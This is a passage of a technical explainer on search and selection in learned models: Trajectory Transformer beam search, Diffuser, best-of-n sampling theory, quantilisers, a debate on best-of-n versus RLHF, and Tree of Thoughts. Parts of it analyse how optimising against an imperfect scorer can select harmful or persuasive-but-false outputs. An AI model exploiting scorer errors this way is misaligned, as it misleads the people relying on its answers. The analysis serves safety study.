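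Choosing one action with beam search could take several seconds, too slow for real-time control of most physical systems. In many environments, a narrower beam or a shorter horizon did not hurt performance, and later work has also found some flexibility in the settings. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) applies beam search to another kind of trajectory model and tests eight combinations of beam settings on a simulated running robot, all with a budget of 32 samples. Seven of the eight beat the strongest competing method.

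*Meta-Adaptive Beam Search Planning for Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning Control of UAVs* (2026) applies beam search to a drone with a robotic arm. A second learned policy continually adjusts the beam's width and depth, since a straight stretch needs less computation than a sharp turn.

### A beam by hand

The three-move game is small enough to search by hand. The 100 recorded games cover only four of its eight sequences, and the last four rows of the table below show how common each one was and what it returned. All the reward comes at the end, so the score of an unfinished game is its reward-to-go, the average return of the recorded games that began that way. For example, the 97 games that began with L returned 366 points, an average of about 3.8.

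Suppose the beam has a width of 2 and the model proposes only moves that somebody made at that point. The table compares the two ranking rules.

| Game so far | Probability | Score | Ranked by probability | Ranked by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.97 | 3.8 | kept | kept |
| R | 0.03 | 8 | kept | kept |
| LL | 0.87 | 3.9 | kept | kept |
| LR | 0.10 | 3 | kept | dropped |
| RL | 0.03 | 8 | dropped | kept |
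| LLL | 0.60 | 2 | first | dropped |
| LLR | 0.27 | 8 | second | tied for first |
| LRL | 0.10 | 3 | dropped | not reached |
| RLR | 0.03 | 8 | not reached | tied for first |

Ranking by probability leads to the most common game, which returns 2, while ranking by score leads to one of the two best recorded games. Without the reward-to-go, every unfinished game would score 0, so the second round of pruning would be arbitrary.

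Neither search reaches RRR, the unplayed game with a predicted return of 11, because the model never generates a second R after a first. If the program tried every move regardless of its probability, RR's predicted return would be high enough to keep it after the second round, and the search would end with RRR, as the exhaustive search did.

The width of the beam matters because the reward-to-go reflects how other players' games turned out. Suppose LLR returned 9 instead of 8. A beam of width 1 would still drop L after the first move, since most games that began with L went badly, and would end with RLR. A beam of width 2 would keep L and find LLR.

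The same applies to the three-cards game, where the conditioned model undervalued a diamond start because random players seldom follow it with two more diamonds. A beam of width 1 would choose a heart for the same reason. A beam of width 4 would keep every pair of cards and find that three diamonds has the highest predicted reward. Looking ahead can therefore correct an error that conditioning on a win could fix only after repeated retraining.

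### One model, three uses

Janner and colleagues use the same kind of model and search for three tasks:

| Task | What the model conditions on | What the beam ranks by |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the data | Recent history | Probability |
| Reach a goal | Recent history and the desired final state | Probability |
| Maximise reward | Recent history | Predicted reward plus reward-to-go |

In the imitation task, the planner predicts a typical future, takes the first action in that future, and then replans. If it predicted only the next action, the method would be ordinary imitation learning. With models trained on expert data, the planner scored 104% of expert performance on Hopper and 109% on a two-legged walking robot.

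This transformer predicts each token only from earlier ones, so a goal at the end of a trajectory would normally have no influence on the actions before it. Janner and colleagues therefore move the final state to the front of the sequence. The model then learns what agents did on the way to a given place, and an operator can enter a new destination. The planner reached the requested positions in a set of four connected rooms without any reward. In a harder version, where the map changed every episode, it reached 94% of the goals on maps it had not seen in training.

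Only the third task makes the system maximise reward. It changes the program that ranks the candidates, and the same trained weights could be used for imitation or reward maximisation.

### The results in 2021

The main tests used fixed datasets from a standard benchmark. The locomotion scores below are averages over nine datasets from three simulated robots, where a score of 100 matches an expert. The AntMaze scores are averages over five datasets in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze and earns a reward only at the goal.

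| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47.7 | 10.9 |
| Earlier planner with a learned model | 47.8 | – |
| Conservative Q-Learning | 77.6 | 44.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | – | 63.2 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 11.8 |
| Trajectory Transformer, beam search | 78.9 | – |
| Trajectory Transformer, beam search with a Q-function | – | 84.0 |

On locomotion, imitation scored 47.7 and the Trajectory Transformer scored 78.9, so there was much to gain beyond copying mixed-quality data. The gap doesn't measure the effect of search alone, since the imitation method also used a different network. The earlier planner did no better than imitation, so planning was not enough by itself. The Trajectory Transformer had a more accurate model than that planner and drew its candidate actions from the model.

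The comparison with the Decision Transformer is closer to a test of searching against asking. Both systems fit a transformer to trajectories, but one conditions on a return and the other compares predicted futures. Search came out ahead on seven of the nine datasets, by 4.2 points on average. That is a modest lead, since the standard error reached nearly 7 points on some datasets. The lead over Conservative Q-Learning was only 1.3 points. (Its score here is much higher than the 63.9 in Chen and colleagues' comparison, because Janner and colleagues took the figure from a later paper.)

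The choice of bins mattered more than either lead. The Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9 with quantile bins and 72.6 with uniform ones. Nearly all of the difference came from one dataset, where uniform bins lowered the score from 95.0 to 40.8. The robot's speeds in that dataset varied so widely that uniform bins were too coarse for the expert's precise movements. On the other eight datasets, the quantile version averaged 76.9 and the uniform version 76.6.

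In AntMaze, the search needed a better guide than reward-to-go. Many recorded runs never reach the goal, so their reward-to-go is zero throughout and gives the planner little information about which way to turn. Janner and colleagues replaced it with a Q-function, a value function that scores an action in a given situation. They took the Q-function from implicit Q-learning, an offline method that uses dynamic programming and can therefore pass value backwards from one run to another where the two meet.

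Beam search with this Q-function scored 84.0, compared with 63.2 for Implicit Q-learning, which turned the same Q-function into a policy in the usual way. This comparison comes closest to isolating the benefit of planning because both methods use the same value estimates. The advantage was largest in the medium and large mazes, although even the guided planner scored only 60.0 and 66.7 on the two large-maze datasets. Janner suggests that a policy trained on a Q-function learns the Q-function's local errors, while a planner uses the Q-function only to filter sequences that are already likely under the model.

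The Decision Transformer averaged 11.8 across the five datasets, scoring zero on all but the smallest maze. The difference between 11.8 and 84.0 reflects both dynamic programming and planning. Janner and colleagues report no AntMaze score for beam search with the ordinary reward-to-go, so how much the Q-function contributes to the planner is unknown.

A Q-function can rank only what the model proposes. In the earlier example with starting points A and C, every run from A took the bad turn at B, so a model whose input included the start at A would never propose the good turn. The Trajectory Transformer's input covers only the last five steps. In a long maze, the starting point soon drops out of that input, and the model can propose a turn taken in runs that started elsewhere.

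### Does sampling from the model prevent exploitation?

Janner and colleagues describe the result as a "fairly simple-looking model-based planning algorithm", which samples candidate actions, predicts their effects and selects the trajectory with the most reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likens the Trajectory Transformer to "a learned simulator plus planner" and the Decision Transformer to a conditional policy. On this account, the Trajectory Transformer is an old type of reward-seeking method with a better predictor.

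Janner and colleagues contrast the Trajectory Transformer with the many planners that treat actions as free variables and adjust them to maximise predicted reward. Such optimisation resembles the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs tuned to fool a classifier, and it can lead to actions for which the model's predictions are badly wrong. The Trajectory Transformer learns actions and states together and samples both, so its candidates tend to resemble recorded behaviour. Janner and colleagues did not need to add an explicit penalty for unfamiliar actions or train several models to detect uncertainty, as other offline methods do.

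The table for the three-move game illustrates the argument, since the search never considered RRR. But a neural network rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero, and the 20 most likely tokens can include some very unlikely ones. A planner that samples hundreds of transitions will therefore sometimes draw a rare action, and ranking by predicted reward will keep that action if its score is high, even if the score is wrong. Sampling from the model makes such mistakes less frequent but doesn't rule them out.

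Elbaz and Salzman make a related objection. Ordinary reward-ranked beam search takes no account of how uncertain a prediction is, and it tends to fill the beam with near copies of one plan. They kept the original trained weights, beam width and horizon, and changed only how the search scores and selects candidates. Their method borrows from portfolio theory in finance. It treats candidate plans as investments and divides the computing effort among them so as to maximise

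Σᵢ wᵢμᵢ − δ × Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼΣᵢⱼ

with a small extra term that adjusts how widely the effort spreads. Here wᵢ is the share of effort for plan i, μᵢ is its expected return, δ sets the aversion to risk, and the matrix entry Σᵢⱼ is large when plans i and j are both uncertain and similar to each other. In one of their examples, three plans have expected returns of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With δ = 1 and without the extra term, the first plan gets about 54% of the effort and the second gets 46%. A beam of width 1 that ranked by expected return would put everything into the first plan.

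On the same nine locomotion datasets, this method averaged 82.4, compared with 78.9 for the original search. The average standard deviation of the scores fell from 12.7 to 4.4. It did worse on two of the nine datasets, scoring 92.4 against 95.0 and 46.0 against 46.9. Since both systems use identical weights, the differences come from the search procedure and from chance variation between the tests. The large drop in variability suggests that ranking by expected reward had selected some plans whose predicted outcomes were uncertain.

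### Folding the planner into the model

In the 2023 thesis, Janner attributes the Trajectory Transformer's weaknesses largely to beam search. More data improves the model but not the planner, so planning eventually becomes the bottleneck. A stronger optimiser does not easily fix this, because it can exploit the model's errors more effectively. Janner therefore aimed to build the planner into the generative model, so that more data would improve its plans as well as its predictions.

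The result was Diffuser, a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. It starts with a grid of random numbers that stands for all the states and actions of a plan, and refines the whole grid over many rounds. A second network predicts the plan's return, and in each round the program shifts the grid slightly to raise this prediction. As before, the program carries out the first action and then plans again.

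Diffuser averaged 77.5 on locomotion, slightly below the Trajectory Transformer. It was much stronger on long routes through simple two-dimensional mazes, where the program fixed the start and the goal and the model filled in the path. There it averaged 119.5, where 100 matches a reference expert, compared with 47.0 for implicit Q-learning. Its step-by-step predictions were less accurate than the Trajectory Transformer's. Its success depended on generating and planning in one process, since when Janner used it only as a predictor inside a conventional planner, the combination did no better than random.

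For reward tasks, the guided process approximately samples from π₀(τ) × exp(R(τ)), the same distribution that exponential weighting gives a conditioned model. The behaviour distribution and the predicted return therefore both influence the plan as the model generates it, and no separate step ranks finished candidates by reward alone.

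## How much optimisation comes from sampling many outputs and keeping the best?

Best-of-n sampling, also called reranking, applies reward only after the model has finished generating, whereas Diffuser uses it at every stage of generating a plan. The model writes n complete outputs independently, a scorer rates them, and a program returns the highest-rated one. Unlike beam search, the procedure never discards an unfinished output, so it works with any scorer that can rate a finished one. Since every candidate comes from the unaltered model, we can also calculate how far the selection moves behaviour from the model's prior.

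### Three early systems

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used the method on grade-school mathematics. Their problems take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic, and one wrong step usually ruins the solution. They built the system in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on about 7,500 problems with written solutions.
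2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each of these problems, and a program marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer.
3. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct.

On new problems, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose one. With 6 billion parameters, this system slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that answered once, so the gain was roughly equal to making the model 30 times larger. The verifier did not help when there was little training data. It estimates the chance of success after every token, so it is a kind of value function. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse cues.

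In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a system that searched the web through a text-only browser to answer questions from a Reddit forum, a task with no answer key. A 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, trained to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, generated the answers, and a reward model trained on about 16,000 human comparisons between answers scored them. Human judges preferred the highest-scoring of 64 answers to a single answer from the same generator 68% of the time. They preferred it to the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time, although imitation alone would not normally be expected to pass 50%.

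Nakano and colleagues also trained the imitator by reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Judges preferred the result to the plain imitator only 58% of the time, and combining it with best-of-n added little. The comparison was uneven because best-of-64 uses far more computation per answer. It can also visit many more websites and score each attempt after seeing what that attempt found. Reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied, which leaves best-of-n less to choose from.

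*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) raised the number of samples to a million per problem. The generator was a transformer with up to 41 billion parameters, trained on public code and then on programs from past contests. The contest programs were labelled correct or incorrect, and every prompt asked for a correct one, so the system conditioned on success before it searched. To make the samples more varied, Li and colleagues had the model write half in Python and half in C++, and they put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompts.

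The scorer ran each program on the example tests in the problem statement. This removed about 99% of the samples but could still leave tens of thousands, and the system could submit only ten. A second model generated more test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on these inputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. On about 10% of problems, none of the samples passed the example tests.

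| Samples per problem | Validation problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.2% |

In ten contests on the Codeforces platform, AlphaCode's average ranking was in the top 54.3%, close to the median competitor. Each gain of a few percentage points required ten times as many samples.

### The distribution that best-of-n produces

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each output. Suppose no two outputs have the same score. Let p be the model's probability of writing output y, and let F(y) be the chance that a single sample scores no higher than y. The best of n samples scores no higher than y only if all n samples do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that all n score strictly lower gives the probability that best-of-n returns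 y:

πₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − (F(y) − p)ⁿ

If a model produces an output y with probability p in a single sample, best-of-n returns y with probability at most np, because it can return y only if y appears among the n samples. The same limit applies to a class of outputs, such as all answers that contain a threat, if p is the total probability of the class.

The KL divergence from the original model is easiest to calculate when each output is very unlikely, as with long texts. An output's rank, u, is the fraction of the model's outputs that score lower.

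1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output with rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹.
2. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the outputs that best-of-n returns, or log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u).
3. For the best of n samples, the average of log u is −1/n.

The result is

KL(πₙ, π₀) = log n − (n − 1)/n

where π₀ is the original model. This comes to about 3.2 nats for n = 64 and 12.8 nats for a million. Several earlier papers had treated the formula as exact in general, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two possible outputs and they are equally likely, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the program draws. The formula is accurate when duplicates are rare among the n samples.

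The shift in the output distribution grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so doubling the number of samples adds at most 0.7 nats. Going from 64 samples to a million takes 15,625 times as many samples and moves the distribution about four times as far.

### A rare harmful output

Suppose a model writes a certain harmful output once in 100,000 samples. How often best-of-n returns it depends on n and on how the scorer ranks it:

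| n | KL divergence, at most | Harmful output has the top score | Harmful output scores above 99% of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.064% | 0.034% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.0% | under 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 63% | practically 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 99.995% | practically 0% |

With 64 samples, the harmful output stays rare even if it has the highest score. If it does have the highest score, the program returns it almost every time with a million samples. If its score is merely good, heavy sampling eliminates it, because a higher-scoring output nearly always turns up. The bound np is uninformative once n reaches 1/p, which here is 100,000.

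The same is true of RRR, the unplayed sequence from the three-move game. If the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 and it has the highest predicted return, best-of-10 chooses it about 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10%, and best-of-10,000 nearly always. As n grows without limit, best-of-n approaches the exhaustive search over every output the model can produce.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had designed an agent with a similar limit, the quantiliser, several years earlier. MIRI's summary, *New paper* (2015), explains that a quantiliser ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected utility and then picks at random from the top fraction q. For example, if the base distribution is what a human would do, a 0.1-quantiliser picks from the best tenth of human behaviour.

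The safety guarantee follows from how the quantiliser changes probabilities. It gives each action in the top fraction 1/q times its original probability, and gives every other action zero. If c(a) is the harm that action a causes, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantiliser = Σ π_q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ π₀(a) × c(a)

where π_q is the quantiliser's policy and π₀ is the base distribution. If ordinary behaviour does £10 of damage per action on average, a 0.01-quantiliser does at most £1,000. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility.

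Best-of-n never multiplies an output's probability by more than n, so its expected harm is at most n times that of the base model. Best-of-64 therefore has the same bound as a quantiliser with q = 1/64. But best-of-64 favours the highest-scoring outputs even within the top 1/64, whereas the quantiliser samples from that fraction without regard to score.

A program can also quantilise exactly by sampling until an output reaches a fixed score and returning that output. If a fraction q of samples reach the score, this takes 1/q draws on average. The returned outputs follow the same distribution as those of a perfectly fitted model conditioned on reaching that score.

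Beirami and colleagues compare the two procedures by win rate, which is the chance that the scorer rates an output above a fresh sample from the original model, with ties counting as half. The quantiliser, which samples to a threshold, has a win rate of 1 − q/2 and a KL divergence of log(1/q). With q = 1/64, it has the same limit on harm as best-of-64 and a win rate of 99.2% at 4.2 nats, compared with 98.5% at 3.2 nats for best-of-64. At 3.2 nats, the quantiliser's win rate would be only 97.9%, lower than that of best-of-64.

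All these guarantees depend on the base distribution being fairly safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the problem of where a trusted distribution would come from. It also cautions that lowering q may seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the LessWrong forum, defends the weaker assumption that the reward function may omit some possible failures but should not omit the mistakes that the human demonstrators often make.

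MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilisers behave badly in repeated games, because the limits on each decision multiply. A 0.1-quantiliser can make an action up to ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so over ten decisions it can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely.

### Close to the highest possible win rate

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out which policy has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. They use the same identity that links exponential weighting to penalised reward maximisation, but replace the reward with the output's rank u. The best policy is

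π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(c × u(y)) / Z

where c sets the strength of the selection and Z normalises the probabilities as before. Best-of-n instead uses the weight n × uⁿ⁻¹ and has a win rate of n/(n + 1).

Best-of-n is nearly optimal for beating the original model on the scorer's ratings while changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. At the same divergence from the original model as best-of-2, the optimal policy wins 67.6% of the time and best-of-2 wins 66.7%. At the divergence of best-of-64, both win 98.46% of the time.

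This result concerns the scorer's ratings, which may not match what people want. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) show that best-of-n still achieves an optimal true win rate with an imperfect learned scorer, provided the scorer usually ranks pairs of typical outputs correctly and n is well chosen. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-n suboptimal, but they measured average true reward and made different assumptions about the scorer's errors. In both analyses, too large an n can select outputs that score highly because of those errors.

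Other theorists compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning under a KL limit. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines whether the two still converge for long sequences in which each token depends on earlier ones.

### Is best-of-n safer than reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score highly on a reward model of human preferences. In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (December 2022), Buck Shlegeris argued that RLHF doesn't seem worse than generating 100 outputs and having another model pick the best. Commenters debated the post at length.

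A commenter called davidad argued that selection is safer than reinforcement learning. Human judges make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive made-up answer to "I don't know". In ordinary text, impressive reasoning tends to be sound, and a predictive model learns this correlation, so selecting its impressive outputs tends to select sound ones too. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can teach it to give impressive answers that are unsound.

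Shlegeris replied that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ideally produces the exponentially weighted version of the original model. This method also selects among outputs the model could already produce, and Shlegeris saw no general reason for it to break correlations more than best-of-n does. Which method does worse at a given reward would depend on how the judges' scores relate to true quality.

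Erik Jenner, another commenter, gave an example in which the impressiveness and soundness of answers are both normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. The most impressive of 1,000 sampled answers would then average about 3.2 for impressiveness and about 1.6 for soundness. Training could instead raise average impressiveness to 3.2 without changing soundness.

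However, a KL penalty discourages that outcome. Shifting X alone adds 7.0 nats of KL divergence, while shifting X by the same amount and letting Y rise with it adds only 5.25. The optimum under the penalty therefore preserves the correlation, which supports Shlegeris's reply as long as training gets close to that optimum.

Sam Marks described a model with three parts. The first produces answers that are both true and persuasive, the second adds only truth, and the third adds only persuasiveness. The output is a weighted average of the three. If each part has a weight of one third, and their average strengths are 1, 1 and 2 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1, then average persuasiveness is 1 and average truth is 0.67.

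| Method | Persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 0.67 |
| Select outputs with a persuasiveness of 2 | 2 | 1.17 |
| Train the weights for persuasiveness | 2 | 0 |

About one sample in 59 is at least this persuasive, so selection is practical here, and it also improves truthfulness. Training instead puts all the weight on the third part and loses the truth entirely. Paul Christiano pointed out that this result depends on a restriction in the example, because the trained model can't represent the distribution that selection produces. Marks also doubted that the example explains the failures people see in practice, since best-of-n sampling can go wrong too.

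Extreme scoring errors are a stronger reason to prefer selection. LawrenceC, another participant in the debate, imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence that wrongly receives 100,000. Choosing at random among the sentences with rewards above 99 returns the bad sentence about once in 10,000 tries. With exponential weighting, the penalty coefficient λ must be about 7,200 just to keep the bad sentence to half of all outputs, and the best ordinary sentence then gets only 1.4% more weight than the worst. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a reward of 100,000 has no more effect than a reward of 101.

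The np bound also protects against rare outputs better than a limit on KL divergence does. Best-of-64 returns the harmful output from the earlier table at most 0.064% of the time. Another policy with the same divergence of 3.2 nats could return it 33% of the time and otherwise behave exactly like the original model. The KL limit alone permits such a policy, though reinforcement learning won't necessarily find it.

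Based on these examples, best-of-n is safer at equal KL when the scorer makes rare but very large errors, or when training falls well short of its ideal result. Neither advantage makes heavy selection safe. Jenner suspected that filtering seems safer partly because people never filter hard enough to match a fine-tuned model's scores.

### How cost limits the pressure

LawrenceC noted that reinforcement learning often finds sentences to which the original model gives a log-probability below −30 nats. For best-of-n to reach a KL divergence of 30 nats, log n − 1 must equal 30, so n must be about 3 × 10¹³. That is roughly 30 million times AlphaCode's largest sample. A version of AlphaCode with about a billion parameters generated 4.74 samples per second on one of Google's TPU chips, and at that speed one chip would take nearly 200,000 years to generate them all. Reinforcement learning does its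 optimisation during training, after which each answer takes only one sample.

Training on the selected outputs gets around this limit. Gui and colleagues' BoNBoN method trains a model on the best and worst of eight samples so that a single new sample resembles the best of eight. If a model copied best-of-8 perfectly, drawing eight samples from the copy and keeping the best would be equivalent to best-of-64. Fifteen such rounds would give best-of-8¹⁵, which is about 3.5 × 10¹³ samples and 30 nats. Real copies are imperfect, and a finite training set can easily miss the rarest outputs, but the optimisation still accumulates over rounds, much as it did in the retraining loop for the three-cards game.

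Selecting in stages is another way around the limit. Suppose a program divides an answer into ten parts and keeps the best of 64 candidates for each part before continuing. It generates about as much text as 64 complete answers, but the KL divergence can reach 10 × 3.2, or about 32 nats. An answer can become up to 64¹⁰ (about 10¹⁸) times as likely as it was originally, rather than 64 times. Harm that depends on one rare choice in one part is still at most 64 times as likely at that point, but an answer whose parts all score highly can become far more common. Beirami and colleagues note that this kind of selection can match ordinary best-of-n's balance of reward and divergence with about a tenth of the candidates. It needs a scorer that can score unfinished answers, such as a value function.

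## How was tree search added to language models in 2023?

Best-of-n sampling finishes every output before scoring it, including outputs that went wrong in the first line. Suppose a problem takes three steps and a model gets each step right one time in ten. Only one complete answer in 1,000 is right, so best-of-n generates about 3,000 steps on average to find one. A program that could recognise a correct step immediately would need about ten candidates for each step, or 30 in all. In 2023, several research groups organised unfinished answers as a tree and used language models to score them.

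Each node of the tree is an unfinished text containing the problem and the steps written so far. Each branch adds one possible next step. Expansion means getting several next steps from the model and adding a node for each. Evaluation means scoring a node by how likely it seems to lead to a good answer. Backtracking means leaving an unpromising branch and returning to an earlier node, which is easy because the program can give the earlier text to the model again.

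In *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, Sharon (2026) describes the usual division of labour. A separate search program stores the tree, chooses which node to expand and decides when to stop. The language model does only local jobs, such as suggesting a next step or rating a partial answer, and keeps no memory of the tree between calls.

### Tree of Thoughts

In May 2023, Yao, Yu and colleagues published *Tree of Thoughts*, the best-known of these systems. They started from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They called each step a thought and let a program choose between alternatives at every step. A thought can be a line of arithmetic, a crossword word or a plan for an essay. It should be short enough for the model to produce varied candidates but long enough to judge, and a single token is usually too short.

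The same model, without any extra training, does two jobs:

1. Proposing steps. The program either samples several steps independently, which suits long and varied steps such as paragraphs, or asks for a list of different steps in one reply, which avoids duplicates when steps are short.
2. Rating nodes. A second prompt asks the model how promising a partial answer is. If quality is hard to rate directly, as with a story, the model compares several candidates and votes for one.

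Yao and colleagues combined these with two standard search methods. Their breadth-first search is beam search with whole steps in place of tokens. It searches the tree one level at a time and keeps the best few nodes at each level. Depth-first search follows the most promising step at each node until it reaches a complete answer or the rating falls too low. It then backtracks to the previous node and tries the next most promising step.

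### A Game of 24 puzzle

In the Game of 24, a player gets four numbers and must combine them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. Every step combines two numbers into one, so a solution takes three steps. One of the puzzles that Yao and colleagues use as an example has the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. Suppose the model proposes these five first steps:

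| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | No |

The search program doesn't have access to the last column, so it has the model rate each node as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The model may base its rating on a few trial combinations, or on the numbers being too big or too small. It rates each node three times, and the program converts the ratings into a score. If the ratings are accurate and the program keeps three nodes, it discards the two dead ends after one step.

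The program then expands the three remaining nodes. From 4, 4 and 10, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, while 4 + 4 = 8 leaves 8 and 10, which can't make 24. The other two nodes can also lead to 4 and 6, through 13 − 9 = 4 and 9 − 3 = 6. The last step is 4 × 6 = 24, so the search finds both (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) and 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)).

After the second step, three nodes have the same numbers left. The program treats them as different because the text that led to them differs, so it may do the same work three times. Sharon lists reliably detecting such duplicates as an open problem.

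A chain-of-thought answer that begins with 4 + 9 = 13 can't reach a correct solution, however good its later steps are. Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of chain-of-thought samples had already failed after the first step.

### How much of the gain came from the tree?

The main experiment used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, on 100 relatively hard puzzles. The tree search kept five nodes per level.

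| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought, one sample | 4.0% |
| Direct answer, one sample | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought, most common of 100 answers | 9.0% |
| Direct answer, at least one of 100 correct | 33% |
| Tree of Thoughts, one node kept per level | 45% |
| Chain of thought, at least one of 100 correct | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, five nodes kept per level | 74% |

The paper mainly compares tree search, which solved 74% of the puzzles, with a single chain of thought, which solved 4%. But tree search generates far more text, so it is fairer to compare it with the best of 100 sampled chains of thought. This measure counts a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 samples is correct, as if a perfect scorer had chosen the answer. Such a scorer is easy to build for this game because it only has to check arithmetic. Sampling alone solved 49% of the puzzles, which accounts for 45 of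 the 70 percentage points between 4% and 74%, and tree search added the other 25.

The tree search also generated slightly less text than the 100 chains of thought, at about 5,500 tokens per puzzle compared with 6,700, but it cost more, at $0.74 per puzzle compared with $0.47. Nearly half the puzzles had a correct answer among the 100 chains, which a perfect scorer could have picked out, but choosing the most common answer solved only 9%.

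Yao and colleagues also divided the two jobs between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, an earlier and weaker model:

| | GPT-4 rates | GPT-3.5 rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 proposes | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 proposes | 31% | 19% |

Performance in this game fell by 10 points with weaker ratings and by 43 with weaker proposals, so the quality of proposals was the main bottleneck. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with mathematics problems, where a large generator with a small verifier did better than a small generator with a large verifier.

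The benefit was smaller on tasks that GPT-4 already did well. On a sample of 100 grade-school mathematics problems, tree search raised accuracy from 86% to 90%. In a writing task, the model had to produce four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence unrelated to the others. It wrote five plans, voted for the best one, then wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. Some of the researchers compared the results with chain-of-thought passages, and preferred the tree-search passage in 41 of 100 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage in 21.

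### When a rating removes the right branch

Depth-first search was tested on a harder task, small crosswords with five words across and five down. At each node, the model suggested words for the remaining clues, with a confidence level for each. It then assessed whether each unfilled clue could still be answered. If it rated any clue "impossible", the program abandoned that branch and backtracked.

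This search filled in 60% of the words correctly, compared with 15.6% for chain-of-thought prompting, and solved 4 of 20 puzzles. A version that always chose the most promising word and never backtracked got 20% of the words right.

Some of the ratings were wrong. The puzzles contain rare words such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which GPT-4 took for a spelling mistake. The program therefore sometimes pruned a correct grid. When Yao and colleagues turned pruning off, the search reached the correct solution in four puzzles, three of which the normal version had not solved within its 100-step limit. But it gave the correct solution as its final answer in only one of the four, and its share of correct words fell to 41.5%, so pruning helped on average.

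### The four phases of Monte Carlo tree search

Breadth-first search can lose the right branch for good because of one bad rating. Monte Carlo tree search can return to any branch and correct its estimates as more results come in. It was already well known from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the game-playing programs from DeepMind that reached superhuman strength at Go. The search repeats a round with four phases:

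1. Selection. The program starts at the root and follows the branch with the highest selection score at each node, until it reaches a node that it has not yet expanded.
2. Expansion. The model proposes next steps from that node, and the program adds them to the tree.
3. Evaluation. The program estimates how good the new position is. In the classic version it plays on to the end, which is called a rollout, and scores the outcome. AlphaZero uses a learned value function instead.
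4. Backup. The program adds the result to the running average of every branch on the path back to the root.

After a fixed number of rounds, the program chooses a step, often the one with the most visits. It can then search again from there or return the best complete answer it has found.

AlphaZero's selection score, in simplified notation, is

score(a) = Q(s, a) + c × p(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

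In this formula, s is the current node and a is a possible next step. Q(s, a) is the average result of the rounds that took step a, N(s, a) is the number of those rounds, and N(s) is the number of visits to the node. p(a | s) is the model's probability for the step, so the behaviour distribution acts as a prior on which steps to try. The constant c sets how much the program explores.

Suppose c is 1 and a node has had 16 visits, one when the program first expanded it and 15 since. Untried steps start with an average of 0.

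| Step | Prior | Average result | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.5 + 0.80 × 4/13 = 0.746 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 + 0.15 × 4/4 = 0.750 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.05 × 4/1 = 0.200 |

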